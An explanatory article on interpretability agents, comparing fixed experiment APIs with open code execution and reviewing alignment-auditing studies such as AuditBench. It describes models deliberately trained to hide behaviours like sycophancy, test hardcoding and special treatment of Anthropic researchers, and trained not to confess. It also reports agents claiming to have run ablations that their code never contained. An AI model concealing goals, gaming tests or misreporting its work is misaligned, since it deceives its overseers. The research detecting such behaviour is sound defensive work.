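# Fixed experiment APIs and open code execution for interpretability agents

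## What interpretability agents do and how much access they can be given

An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses, runs and interprets experiments on another model, over several steps, to explain how that model works. The model under study is called the target model, and the language model that drives the agent is called its backbone. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers already have automatic methods for finding which parts of a network matter for a given task. Explaining what each part does is slower, because a researcher has to read the results, guess the part's function and design tests of that guess. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as still largely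 manual and hard to scale.

Interpretability agents attempt to automate interpretability research, and their designers disagree about how much access to give them. Some agents can only request experiments from a short prepared list. Others can write and run any code, sometimes with internet access.

### One attention head in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers with twelve attention heads in each. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain what head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) contributes to that prediction, and they published part of a run.

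GPT-2 is a transformer, like most current language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, which every layer updates. Researchers call these running lists the residual stream, and they call the values that a network computes on a particular input its activations. An attention head moves information between tokens. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, a head first computes a table of weights

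A = softmax(QᵀK / √d)

and then adds W_O V Aᵀ to the residual stream. Q, K and V are three linear projections of the residual stream, W_O is a fourth matrix, and d is the size of the head. The weights in A determine which tokens the head reads from. V and W_O determine what it writes.

An agent can use the attention pattern, the relevant row of A, to see where head 9.9 reads from when the model reaches the final "to". To examine what the head writes there, it can use the logit lens, which converts an activation h from the middle of the network into a probability for every token. The formula is p = softmax(W_U LN(h)), where LN is the model's final normalisation step and W_U is the matrix that normally produces its predictions. It is easy to read too much into the result. Barez and colleagues point out that activations in the middle of a network may not be in the format that W_U decodes, and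 that later layers do not necessarily use a token that the lens recovers.

A head could attend to "Mary" and write "Mary" without the rest of the network using that output, so checking whether the head matters requires an intervention. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a second sentence with different names, saves the output of head 9.9, and inserts it into the run on the first sentence. If the probability of "Mary" drops, the head was contributing to that prediction. Ablation is a blunter intervention that removes or neutralises the head's output, for instance by replacing it with zeros or an average value. Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations, h + αv, to shift the model's behaviour in a particular way. The direction v is often the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Causal validation means testing an explanation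 with interventions like these instead of by observation alone.

Researchers can study features as well as heads. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to split activations into many features, few of which are active at once, in the hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name. To name a feature, researchers usually start with a dataset search, in which they run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature responds most strongly, and look for what those passages have in common. The same search works for heads.

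### From hypothesis to revised hypothesis

Haklay and colleagues' agent works in rounds. In each round it analyses the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that would explain them, and requests new experiments, stating the purpose of each. The run ends when the agent returns a final hypothesis and requests no further experiments. Across six published tasks, it averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 function calls per component analysed.

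In the published trace for head 9.9, the agent starts from attention patterns and logit-lens readings that the researchers had prepared. From the final "to", the head puts a weight of 0.81 on "Joseph" in a sentence where Gregory is the giver, and 0.87 on "Ryan" in one where Kenneth is the giver. Its output strongly promotes whichever name it attends to. Five hypotheses fit these observations. The head might pick out the recipient after verbs of giving, the other person whatever the verb is, or the first name in the sentence. It might also follow a crude rule about positions, or combine meaning with grammar. The agent then requests a patching experiment, along with sentences that use other verbs ("talked to", "listened to"), swap the order of the names, or include three people.

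By the end of the run, the agent describes head 9.9 as finding the human recipient of an action. It says the head attends to the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name, but does not respond this way to companies or planets. It also reports that ablating the head lowers the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16. The agent had no separate ablation function, so these figures presumably come from patching.

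It also claims that the head carries structural information rather than the identity of a name, because patching did not transfer specific names. This is hard to reconcile with the agent's own logit-lens readings, in which the head's output pointed almost entirely at one name, and with the original human analysis, which calls 9.9 a "name mover head" that copies the recipient's name forward. Other heads may have masked the patch's effect. The human analysis assigns the same job to heads 9.6 and 10.0, which could have kept working normally during the patch. Patching all three heads at once would test this.

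This head is also a compromised test case, because Claude Opus 4.1 listed 9.9 among the name movers when Haklay and colleagues asked it to recall the circuit without running anything. They also ran the agent on partly scrambled results, and its accuracy fell when the scrambling was heavy, so recall cannot fully explain its performance. Still, a correct answer here is weak evidence that the agent reached it through experiments, and Khan and colleagues left the task out of their benchmark for this reason.

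Their agent, HyVE, runs a stricter version of the loop. It proposes one hypothesis at a time and writes a plan that states in advance which results would support or refute it. It then carries out the intervention and gives a yes-or-no verdict. A refuted hypothesis goes back into the context for the next attempt. After three failed attempts, HyVE moves on and keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation, so the designers as well as the agent decide when an investigation stops.

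### Five levels of access

The same loop can run with very different permissions. It helps to separate five levels.

| Level of access | What the agent submits | What runs the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Results computed in advance | Nothing | A script that people ran beforehand |
| Structured tool calls | The name of a permitted function, with its arguments | A separate program |
| Programs over a tool library | A program that combines prepared functions | An interpreter that exposes those functions |
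| Custom Python in an isolated environment | Any Python program | An interpreter with limited files, processes and permissions, and no internet access |
| Open code execution with internet access | Any code, including shell commands | A notebook or shell with a network connection |

When results are computed in advance, the language model only interprets them. Haklay and colleagues built such a system as a baseline. They applied every tool to ten prompts, patched against ten randomly drawn alternatives, and gave Claude all the output at once. For head 9.9, the output shows that attention goes to the recipient, but Claude has no way to test whether the head ignores companies. The system is not strictly an agent, because it chooses no experiments, but it is a useful minimum for comparison.

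Structured tool calls let the agent act on the suspicion. It writes a new sentence, "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to", and names the attention function, the token position and the head. An external program runs the request and returns the numbers. Haklay and colleagues' main agent works at this level with four functions, which return token positions, attention patterns, logit-lens readings and patching results. The patching function's documentation describes a separate result for each head, so the agent can't patch heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together. It would have to leave the question open or wait for a person to add a function.

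An agent that writes programs over a tool library could generate several hundred sentences from a template, call the attention function on each, keep the ones where head 9.9 does not favour the recipient, and patch only those. The agent still uses a prepared function for every operation on GPT-2, but it writes the loops and conditions between them itself, and the intermediate numbers don't have to pass through the backbone. It still can't run the joint patch unless the library has a function that allows it. MAIA, the multimodal agent that Rott Shaham and colleagues published in 2024, is an agent of this kind.

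Custom Python removes that obstacle by letting the agent work on the loaded model directly. The agent can write a few lines that replace the outputs of all three heads in the same forward pass, then compute any statistic from the result. HyVE works this way, running its generated code in a sandboxed subprocess against a model that is already in memory. An agent in an isolated environment still cannot fetch anything that was not already provided there.

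With open code execution and internet access, the agent could download a large corpus and search it for ordinary sentences that activate head 9.9. It could install a new analysis package, or load a second model, such as Pythia-160M, and look for a head that does the same job. Checks on ordinary text can matter a good deal. When Haklay and colleagues checked a Pythia-160M head that earlier work had labelled a "previous-token" head, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of 150 examples from a general text collection. The agent could also find the original paper on GPT-2 and copy the answer. General coding agents come close to this level without special preparation. Tan (2025) observes in a conference talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, that Claude Code and Gemini will already look for circuits when instructed to. Whether they have internet access depends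 on how the user has set them up.

### What "API or code" bundles together

The common labels for these systems, "API-based" and "code-based", each combine four decisions that a designer can make separately.

A fixed experiment API is a list of prepared experiment functions that the designer chooses for the agent. These functions vary widely in how much they do. A single call in the system of Haklay and colleagues might return one attention pattern. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, the agent coordinates whole pipelines. One extracts sparse-autoencoder features from a model's activations and picks out the features that mark each category of text. Another uses the resulting folder to explain a chosen feature. An agent restricted to pipeline calls like these can launch a small study with one request but has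 little say in how the study runs.

How much a structured request restricts an agent depends on what executes it. HyVE's backbone can make only three kinds of tool call: list a directory, read a file, and execute Python. The last takes an arbitrary program as its argument, so the short list restricts HyVE very little. Khan and colleagues also supply helper functions for inspecting attention, ablating and patching. HyVE can use these, write its own code, or mix the two, since only the executor can confine an agent to a library.

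Network access is a separate choice from code execution. A designer can include web search in a fixed list of functions, or let an agent run arbitrary code on a machine with no network connection. In interpretability, network access affects how far an answer can be trusted as a discovery, as well as what the agent can do, because the agent could look up a published finding. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude no way to retrieve documents, so their concern about memorised findings is limited to its training data. They note that evaluations of a system with search would also have to account for retrieved findings.

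Tan proposes that every interpretability agent should leave behind its plan, code and findings, because his team reviewed agents' work and found cases where the agent claimed to have run ablation studies but the code contained none. A reader with only the findings could not have caught this. The choice between an API and a shell does not determine how good the record is, since a system built on structured calls may discard their arguments and an open shell may log every command.

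Bundling these decisions makes comparisons hard to interpret. Suppose an API agent with complete logs and no network access produces results that others can repeat, and a shell agent with network access and incomplete logs does not. The API might explain the difference, but so might the logs.

### Flexibility, containment and reproducibility

Research flexibility is the range of experiments an agent can run without a person writing new code for it. In the opening task, patching three heads jointly is a fair test of this flexibility, because it is an ordinary next step after the first results and the designer may not have foreseen it.

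Containment means limits on what the agent can read, change or reach outside its assigned experiment. If the assignment involves reading GPT-2's activations, containment would still prevent the agent from overwriting the saved copy of GPT-2, opening a file that holds the reference answers, or sending data to an outside server. Containment depends on what the setup permits, so a run without incident is weak evidence of containment.

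Experiments are reproducible if another person can rerun them from the record and get the same results. This doesn't require the agent to behave the same way twice. Haklay and colleagues report substantial variation between runs, which they attribute to randomness in the backbone, and they repeated each component analysis three times and averaged the scores. Someone with the exact function calls and the same copy of GPT-2 can repeat the experiments from any one of those runs without the backbone. Tan uses a somewhat wider definition, which also allows a second agent to reimplement parts of the work and check whether it gets the same findings. Under either definition, a reproducible result can still be misinterpreted. For example, rerunning the patching on head 9.9 could produce the same drop in probability without showing whether the head carries a name or only a position.

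## How agents work through structured tool calls

With structured tool calls, the agent decides which experiment to run and a separate program runs it. Haklay and colleagues' circuit-analysis agent is a useful example because they published its function definitions, its system prompt, and part of a run.

### What the agent starts with

A circuit is the set of components in a network that together perform one task. Each component is either an attention head or an MLP, the block in each layer that processes every token separately. The agent is given a circuit that earlier researchers found, rather than searching for one itself. It receives the components one at a time, along with 20 example sentences and the token position to study. Once the agent has described all the components, Claude groups the descriptions by shared function in a separate request, without any new experiments.

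The agent has four functions, and all of them return text.

| Function | What the agent supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Token positions | Sentences | Every token with its index |
| Attention patterns | Sentences, a position in each, and a list of heads | How strongly each head attends to the other tokens |
| Logit lens | Sentences, a position in each, a list of heads or MLPs, and optionally some tokens of interest | Token probabilities decoded from the component's output, by default the top 20 |
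| Activation patching | Pairs of sentences, a position in each, a list of heads or MLPs, and optionally some tokens of interest | Changes in token probabilities, by default for the top 10 tokens |

Some of the agent's skill as an experimenter comes from the people who wrote its system prompt, which includes much guidance on research method as well as function descriptions. Haklay and colleagues require the agent to run patching experiments, ask it to try sentences from outside the original set, and forbid it to invent results. They also explain how to read a patching result. For instance, a rise in the correct token's probability means the component was interfering. No change means either that the component has no effect or that both sentences gave it the same relevant information.

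### One round of requests

The agent starts with prepared readings for ten of the example sentences. In each round, it submits its hypotheses and a complete list of function calls.

In the published run on head 9.9, the first list contains the patching experiment, requests for attention patterns on the new sentences, and a logit-lens check of the same sentences. The program runs the whole list before returning any output, so the agent can't use an earlier result to adjust a later call in the same list.

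The calls look like lines of Python, and a well-formed call can still measure the wrong thing. The agent requests attention from position 10 for all three of its sentences with new verbs. Counting one token for each word or full stop, "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" has eleven tokens, while "Robert and Lisa entered the room. Robert looked at" has ten. Position 10 can't be the last word in both, so at least one request probably measures attention from the wrong token. The token-position function is meant to prevent this mistake, but the agent has not yet used it. The researchers' documentation for the patching function seems to contain a similar mistake. It gives 10 as the position of "Italy" in an example where, by the same count, "Italy" is at position 12.

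A program can easily check that a position is a whole number within the length of the sentence, but it has no simple way to check that this is the position the agent meant.

### A patching call from start to finish

Suppose the agent is testing whether head 9.9 carries the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. The call below follows the published function definition, but the sentence pair and all the numbers are illustrative.

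| Argument | Value |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
| Counterfactual prompt | "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Peter gave a drink to" |
| Position in each prompt | 13, the final "to" |
| Component | Layer 9, head 9 |
| Tokens to report | "Mary", "John", "Anna" |

The program inserts the head's output at position 13 of the counterfactual prompt into a run on the clean prompt, and compares the result with an unaltered run on the clean prompt. For each token t it returns

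Δ(t) = p_patched(t) − p_clean(t).

If the probability of "Mary" falls from 0.70 to 0.56, the function returns −0.14, which is within the range the agent reported for this head.

The agent can conclude that the head's normal output was helping GPT-2 predict "Mary" in this sentence. It can also conclude that this output contains information other than "the first person mentioned". The two prompts differ only in their names, and the recipient comes first in both, so a head that sent forward only that information would have produced the same output in both runs, and the patch would have changed nothing. The agent cannot conclude that the head does this alone, or that it does the same after other verbs.

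The number would have meant something different with another counterfactual. *Attribution Patching*, a post on the Alignment Forum, studies the same task in GPT-2 small with a pair of prompts that keep both names but change the giver, from "John gave the bag to" to "Mary gave the bag to". This changes both the recipient's name and the recipient's position in the sentence, so a drop would show that the head's output depends on who is giving, but not whether the head carries the recipient's name or position.

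The post also describes patching in the opposite direction, which means running the altered prompt and inserting activations from the clean one to see which restore the right answer. This can reveal the contribution of a head that has backups. The agent could do this by swapping its two prompts, but the function's terms might confuse it, because the function calls the clean prompt the "source", a word researchers often use for the run that supplies the activation.

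### What the designer decides in advance

The illustrative call can also show how a default hides a finding. Suppose head 9.9 really does copy names. The patch then takes some support away from "Mary" and gives the same amount to "Anna". This support takes the form of logits, the raw scores that softmax converts into probabilities. If the patch changes the logit of token t by δ(t), the new probability is

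p′(t) = p(t)e^δ(t) / Σ_u p(u)e^δ(u),

where the sum runs over all tokens u. "Anna" starts with a tiny probability because no Anna appears in the clean sentence.

| Token | Change in logit | Clean probability | Patched probability | Returned change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | −0.6 | 0.70 | 0.56 | −0.14 |
| "John" | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| "Anna" | +0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | +0.0002 |

The patch moved the logits of "Mary" and "Anna" by equal amounts, but the function returns probabilities, which barely show the effect on "Anna". The probability of "John" rises even though its logit did not change, because probabilities must add up to one. If the agent names no tokens of interest, the function reports only the ten most probable tokens, which may not include "Anna".

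Something like this may have happened in the published run, where the agent concluded that patching did not transfer specific names. Its final hypothesis gives no probabilities for those names. The missing transfer could be explained by backup heads or by the choice to report changes in probability. *Attribution Patching* instead measures the difference between two logits, which would have shown a shift of 1.2 for "Mary" and "Anna".

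In the underlying library, TransformerLens, the general patching function in *transformer_lens.patching* takes two pieces of code as arguments: the measure and the rule for inserting the saved activation. Haklay and colleagues' version fixes both in advance, so the agent only has to supply text and numbers.

They also drop the first token from every attention pattern and rescale the remaining weights to add up to one. The dropped token is a marker for the start of the text. Heads with nothing to do often put most of their attention there, which makes the other weights hard to compare. But the rescaling,

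a′_j = a_j / (1 − a_0),

where a_0 is the weight on the marker, also removes the evidence that a head has nothing to do. A head that puts 0.96 on the marker and 0.03 on "Mary" comes back as putting 0.75 on "Mary". A head that puts 0.05 on the marker and 0.71 on "Mary" comes back with almost the same figure. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

The logit lens has a similar limitation if the function applies the published formula directly to a head's output. The normalisation step rescales its input to a standard size, so LN(h) and LN(h/100) are nearly identical, and a head that writes almost nothing can still appear to predict a name confidently.

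These choices are relevant to the agent's claim that head 9.9 fails to activate for companies and planets. The clearest sign of an inactive head would be attention moving to the start marker, but the function discards that measurement. Patching is the only one of the four functions that measures how much a component's output matters, which is a good reason to require it.

The argument types also limit what the agent can study. It can name a whole head or a whole MLP, but not a single neuron, a direction in the activations, or a sparse-autoencoder feature. It also can't combine two measurements in one run. In the original human analysis of this circuit, heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 turn the name movers' attention away from the giver. To check this, a researcher would patch head 7.9 and see whether the attention of head 9.9 changes. The agent can do each step separately, but it can't read attention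 during a patched run, so it would have to guess at the connection from changes in token probabilities.

The agent also can't set the batch size, which is the number of sentences that pass through the network together. The functions accept lists of sentences but have no argument for batch size. It is sensible to leave this to the program, because batch size affects memory and speed but should barely affect the results. The total number of sentences matters much more, and large samples are impractical because the agent has to write out each new sentence and read back each result as text.

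### The agent against a single pass

Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six circuits that human researchers had already explained. The smallest has 8 heads in GPT-2 small and completes three-letter acronyms. The largest has 64 heads in LLaMA-7B, a larger model from Meta, and keeps track of which object is in which box. The agent made 6,382 function calls in all. Claude grouped each complete set of descriptions five times.

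The researchers scored each explanation by giving it to GPT-5 with the human descriptions of that circuit's clusters and asking which description the explanation matched. The single-pass baseline, in which Claude only interprets results computed in advance, did about as well as the agent. Both came reasonably close to the human explanations but didn't consistently match them.

Haklay and colleagues also compared the two systems on a measure that needs no human explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the model's output. The researchers swapped the weights that determine where each head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it writes. They measured how much each swap changed the model's predictions on 40 examples, then averaged the two effects to get a distance between the heads. A grouping scores higher, on a scale from −1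 to 1, when it puts heads that are close by this measure together.

On the five circuits scored this way, the human groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the single-pass system between −0.09 and 0.02. The agent scored higher than the single-pass system on two circuits and lower on three, mostly by less than the variation between runs. So GPT-5's judgements alone don't explain the agent's apparent lack of advantage.

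Haklay and colleagues reply that scoring only the final answer does not measure the quality of the investigation. Their agent tests a hypothesis on new sentences to see how far it holds, but this testing does not count toward the agent's score.

GPT-5 scores each explanation by matching it to one of two to seven descriptions, depending on the circuit, so a rough explanation can earn the same mark as a careful one. The agent's account of head 9.9 would probably match the description of a name mover, even though the agent also claims that the head doesn't carry the identity of a name. An accurate explanation can also be marked wrong if it disagrees with the original researchers' label. In the box-tracking circuit, they labelled 40 heads as fetching the correct object, but when Haklay and colleagues checked these heads on 500 examples, one attended most strongly to the correct object only 2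 per cent of the time.

Still, their reply does not show that the agent's extra experiments led to better explanations. A direct test would be to have both systems predict how a head behaves on new sentences, including ones about companies, and score the predictions.

The same pattern appears in work on sparse-autoencoder features. *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares an agent with Delphi, a software library from the research group EleutherAI that generates labels from a feature's activating examples. The agent could test hypotheses, steer the model and revise its labels, but it only matched Delphi's scores. Human experts with a full set of analysis tools scored below both, which is reason to doubt the scoring method at least as much as the agent.

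*The Story is Not the Science* introduces AI evaluators that examine the code and data behind an interpretability result as well as the written account. According to *MechEvalAgent*, a post about the same system, the evaluators check whether the work is internally consistent, its code runs, and its findings generalise.

### Calls that run a whole study

A designer can also make each call cover much more work. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, the InterpAgent system has a supervisor that passes work to two subagents. FeatureFinder searches for features and FeatureExplainer explains them. The supervisor can use either one alone or alternate between them.

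The FeatureFinder subagent has one function to set up the files and another to run the entire statistical search. It can use the function arguments to choose the layer, the categories of text, the number of prompts and the way to combine activations across tokens, but not to change the statistical thresholds. FeatureExplainer can choose a feature and the number of rounds. A language model writes the hypotheses and test sentences, and a standard set of seven scores ranks the hypotheses. The circuit-analysis agent has fewer kinds of measurement available, but it decides after every round which one to use next.

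InterpAgent's FeatureFinder searches layer 0 unless someone specifies another layer, and this default can affect a whole study. When its developers searched three layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, they found no features for harmful content at layer 0, one at layer 8 and three at layer 11. A user who asked for such features and accepted the default would probably have concluded that there were none. For mathematical notation, the developers found three features at layer 0 and none at layer 11, so no single default would suit both searches.

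FeatureExplainer also stops early if a language model judges a feature to be unrelated to the topics under study. This saves work, but a feature that responds to something unexpected may never get an explanation. FeatureExplainer makes steering optional and leaves it out of the ranking by default, whereas the circuit-analysis agent must run patching experiments.

The InterpAgent paper reports that revising a label usually improves it, but its results are weak evidence for this. It compared an initial label with up to four revisions and recorded which ranked first on the seven scores. A revision won for 83 per cent of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64 per cent with GPT-4o mini. If all five labels were equally good, one of the four revisions would win 80 per cent of the time. Claude and Gemini are close to that level, and GPT-4o mini is below it.

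Individual cases show the benefit of revising labels more clearly. The initial label for one feature described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the feature responds to informal French, which only the revised labels mentioned.

InterpAgent's prepared functions also restrict it less than they appear to, because each function returns Python code that the subagent must then run with a general-purpose Python tool. The developers instruct FeatureExplainer never to modify the code unless asked, but a subagent that ignored this instruction could run a different program.

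## How the choice of tools shapes what an agent finds

A fixed list of functions lets researchers measure what one function is worth. They give the same agent the same target models, instructions and budget, run it with and without the function, and compare how often it succeeds:

uplift = success rate with the function − success rate without it.

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran the comparison in reverse on MAIA, by removing tools. This comparison is harder with an agent that has a shell, because the agent may be able to rebuild the tools that researchers remove.

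The main evidence comes from alignment auditing, in which an investigator searches a model for unwanted behaviour. An auditing agent reports what the model does, such as flattering its users, rather than which heads or features are responsible, but it uses many of the same tools, including the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and steering. Auditing is easier to score because researchers can train a behaviour into the model and check whether the agent finds it.

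### Anthropic's investigator agent

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Marks, trentbrick and colleagues (2025) introduced an agent that can chat with a target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. They tested it on a model trained to hide a goal, a challenge Anthropic had earlier set for human teams. The agent found the goal in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions, and it tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and added an outer loop to combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

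Much of that rise could come from more attempts. If each investigation succeeds independently with probability 0.13, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − 0.87ⁿ, which is 43 per cent for four investigations and 75 per cent for ten. The outer loop then has to recognise the right finding among the wrong ones.

Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a semantic search of the training data were key to winning. This result comes from one target model, which the team also used while developing the agent.

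### AuditBench's 56 target models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta language model, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in many ordinary replies. Others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally.

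Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Every model was then trained not to confess. Half were trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates replies that reveal nothing, and half with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also trains the model away from replies that confess. KTO produced the more secretive models.

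The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always set a system prompt, send messages and continue a conversation. One of the 13 configurations offers only these actions, and each of the other 12 adds a tool. Haiku investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, not counting tool outputs, and then submits ten guesses. The run succeeds if a language model judges that any guess captures the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each configuration 16 times on each model, so each overall rate below is based on 896 runs.

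| What Haiku has in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with an auxiliary model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with an auxiliary model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with an auxiliary model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques, with Haiku writing each prompt | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
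| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Allowing ten guesses is generous, since a list of common faults would include some of these behaviours. But every configuration gets ten, so the generous limit should affect the absolute rates more than the differences between tools.

In text completion, the target continues raw text with no chat formatting. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. Prefilling fixes the first words of its reply. All three can draw out things a model has learned not to say as an assistant, but none of them helped when Haiku had to write each prompt itself. They helped a great deal when a single call had an auxiliary model write 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the target's responses.

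It is unclear how much of this gain comes from variety. One large call can return 100 responses of up to 128 tokens each, and none of that text counts towards Haiku's 25,000 tokens. Haiku therefore gets far more output from the target, as well as more varied output. A batch tool that sent the same prompt 100 times would help separate the effect of volume from that of variety.

The best tool's success rate also varied widely between targets. Text completion with an auxiliary model succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on document-trained models given supervised fine-tuning against confession, and in 82.6 per cent on those given KTO. The four groups of models are the same size, so the tool must have averaged about 31 per cent on conversation-trained models. With this tool, the target continues raw documents, which are what the document-trained models learned from. On conversation-trained models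 with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Fixed configurations also let Sheshadri and colleagues repeat the whole comparison when they found a mistake. Some KTO models were adding an invented user message to the end of their replies because an average of 11.2 per cent of the training pairs wrongly had a user's message as the reply to learn. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. This probably explains why their March 2026 summary gives a slightly different rate for chat alone, about 37 per cent.

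### Where access to activations helped

Five of the tools read or change the target's activations. Three read them with a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens or an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations). The other two steer the target, either towards honesty or in a direction derived from replies that begin with a confession.

These five tools helped on document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning against confession, averaging 46.9 per cent compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. That average includes honesty steering, which scored 11 points below chat alone on these models, so the other four must have averaged about 51 per cent. The five tools made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the same fine-tuning. On KTO models, they averaged 3.5 points below chat alone if the models were document-trained and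 3.8 points below if they were conversation-trained.

Activation oracles and confession steering did best. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens gave little benefit on any group as a whole, though the sparse autoencoder helped in individual cases. For example, one target expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. On the document-trained version with supervised fine-tuning, Haiku identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the sparse autoencoder. Features related to AI governance and regulation had prompted it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two tools that use an auxiliary model. Sheshadri and colleagues used this target and 11 others to develop their tools, so these results may somewhat overstate how well the tools work.

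None of the five tools helped Haiku find the special treatment of Anthropic researchers. With user sampling and an auxiliary model, Haiku found it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version, both with supervised fine-tuning. The target wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and Haiku then compared how it treated people from different AI companies.

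The design of the reading tools may have contributed to this failure. The functions for the sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle take no arguments and always return precomputed readings from the same 50 generic prompts. Haiku can otherwise run its own experiments, but it can't use these tools to get readings from a suspicious conversation. AuditBench shows how much these fixed readings help, but not how much an agent would gain from choosing where to apply a sparse autoencoder.

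### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. In one test, they gave a tool's outputs to Haiku in a single prompt and asked for ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In another, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 the behaviour and asked it to judge whether each output was strong evidence for it. Tools that produced good evidence in these tests often failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes for it.

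One problem is that agents don't use the tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, Haiku never called it. The version with an auxiliary model reliably surfaced some behaviours in document-trained models, but when Haiku had to write the prompts itself, it succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15 per cent of runs. It also used prefilling poorly, often supplying an opening that the target would probably have written anyway.

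Tools can also distract an agent from a search that would have worked. Runs that read the Petri summaries probed the target about a third as often as runs with chat alone. Half of the runs with summaries used their probes to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which chat-only runs almost never raised. The summaries did help Haiku identify a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, raising its success from 17 of 64 runs to 41. But its success on a model with a strong concern for animal welfare fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37. Honesty steering distracted agents in a different way, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

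Finally, an agent can see the evidence without drawing the right conclusion. One target writes code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but Haiku followed up with generic puzzles and coding questions instead of checking for hardcoded answers. In another case, the Petri summaries described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and Haiku mistook this for sycophancy.

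The tests without an investigator also used only one prompt, "What is your goal?", for the three reading tools. The agent received readings from 50 prompts, so it had much more material to sort through, which may account for part of the gap.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Researchers had implanted all of the behaviours above, but *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. Its system, CHIVE, collects a target model's responses to a large set of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and looks for unexpected behaviour. An investigator agent then edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures whether the behaviour becomes more or less common.

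In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses, apparently because it relied on the names "max" and "min" instead of working through the arithmetic. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction test. A second agent, the predictor, read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads activations. The tools were an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder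 and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary text. Unlike Haiku in AuditBench, these predictors could choose which parts of the conversation to examine.

The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
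|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues also found no improvement with a second target, Qwen3-8B. Changing the number of tool calls or token positions did not help, nor did having another model, Claude Fable 5, try to optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight.

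The predictors did use the readings, but the readings misled them about as often as they helped. In one conversation, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video platform Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. The natural-language autoencoder described famous streamers at those tokens, and xqc is a famous streamer. Opus therefore lowered its estimate, from 0.56 to 0.32, that changing the default would matter, but the change eliminated the behaviour.

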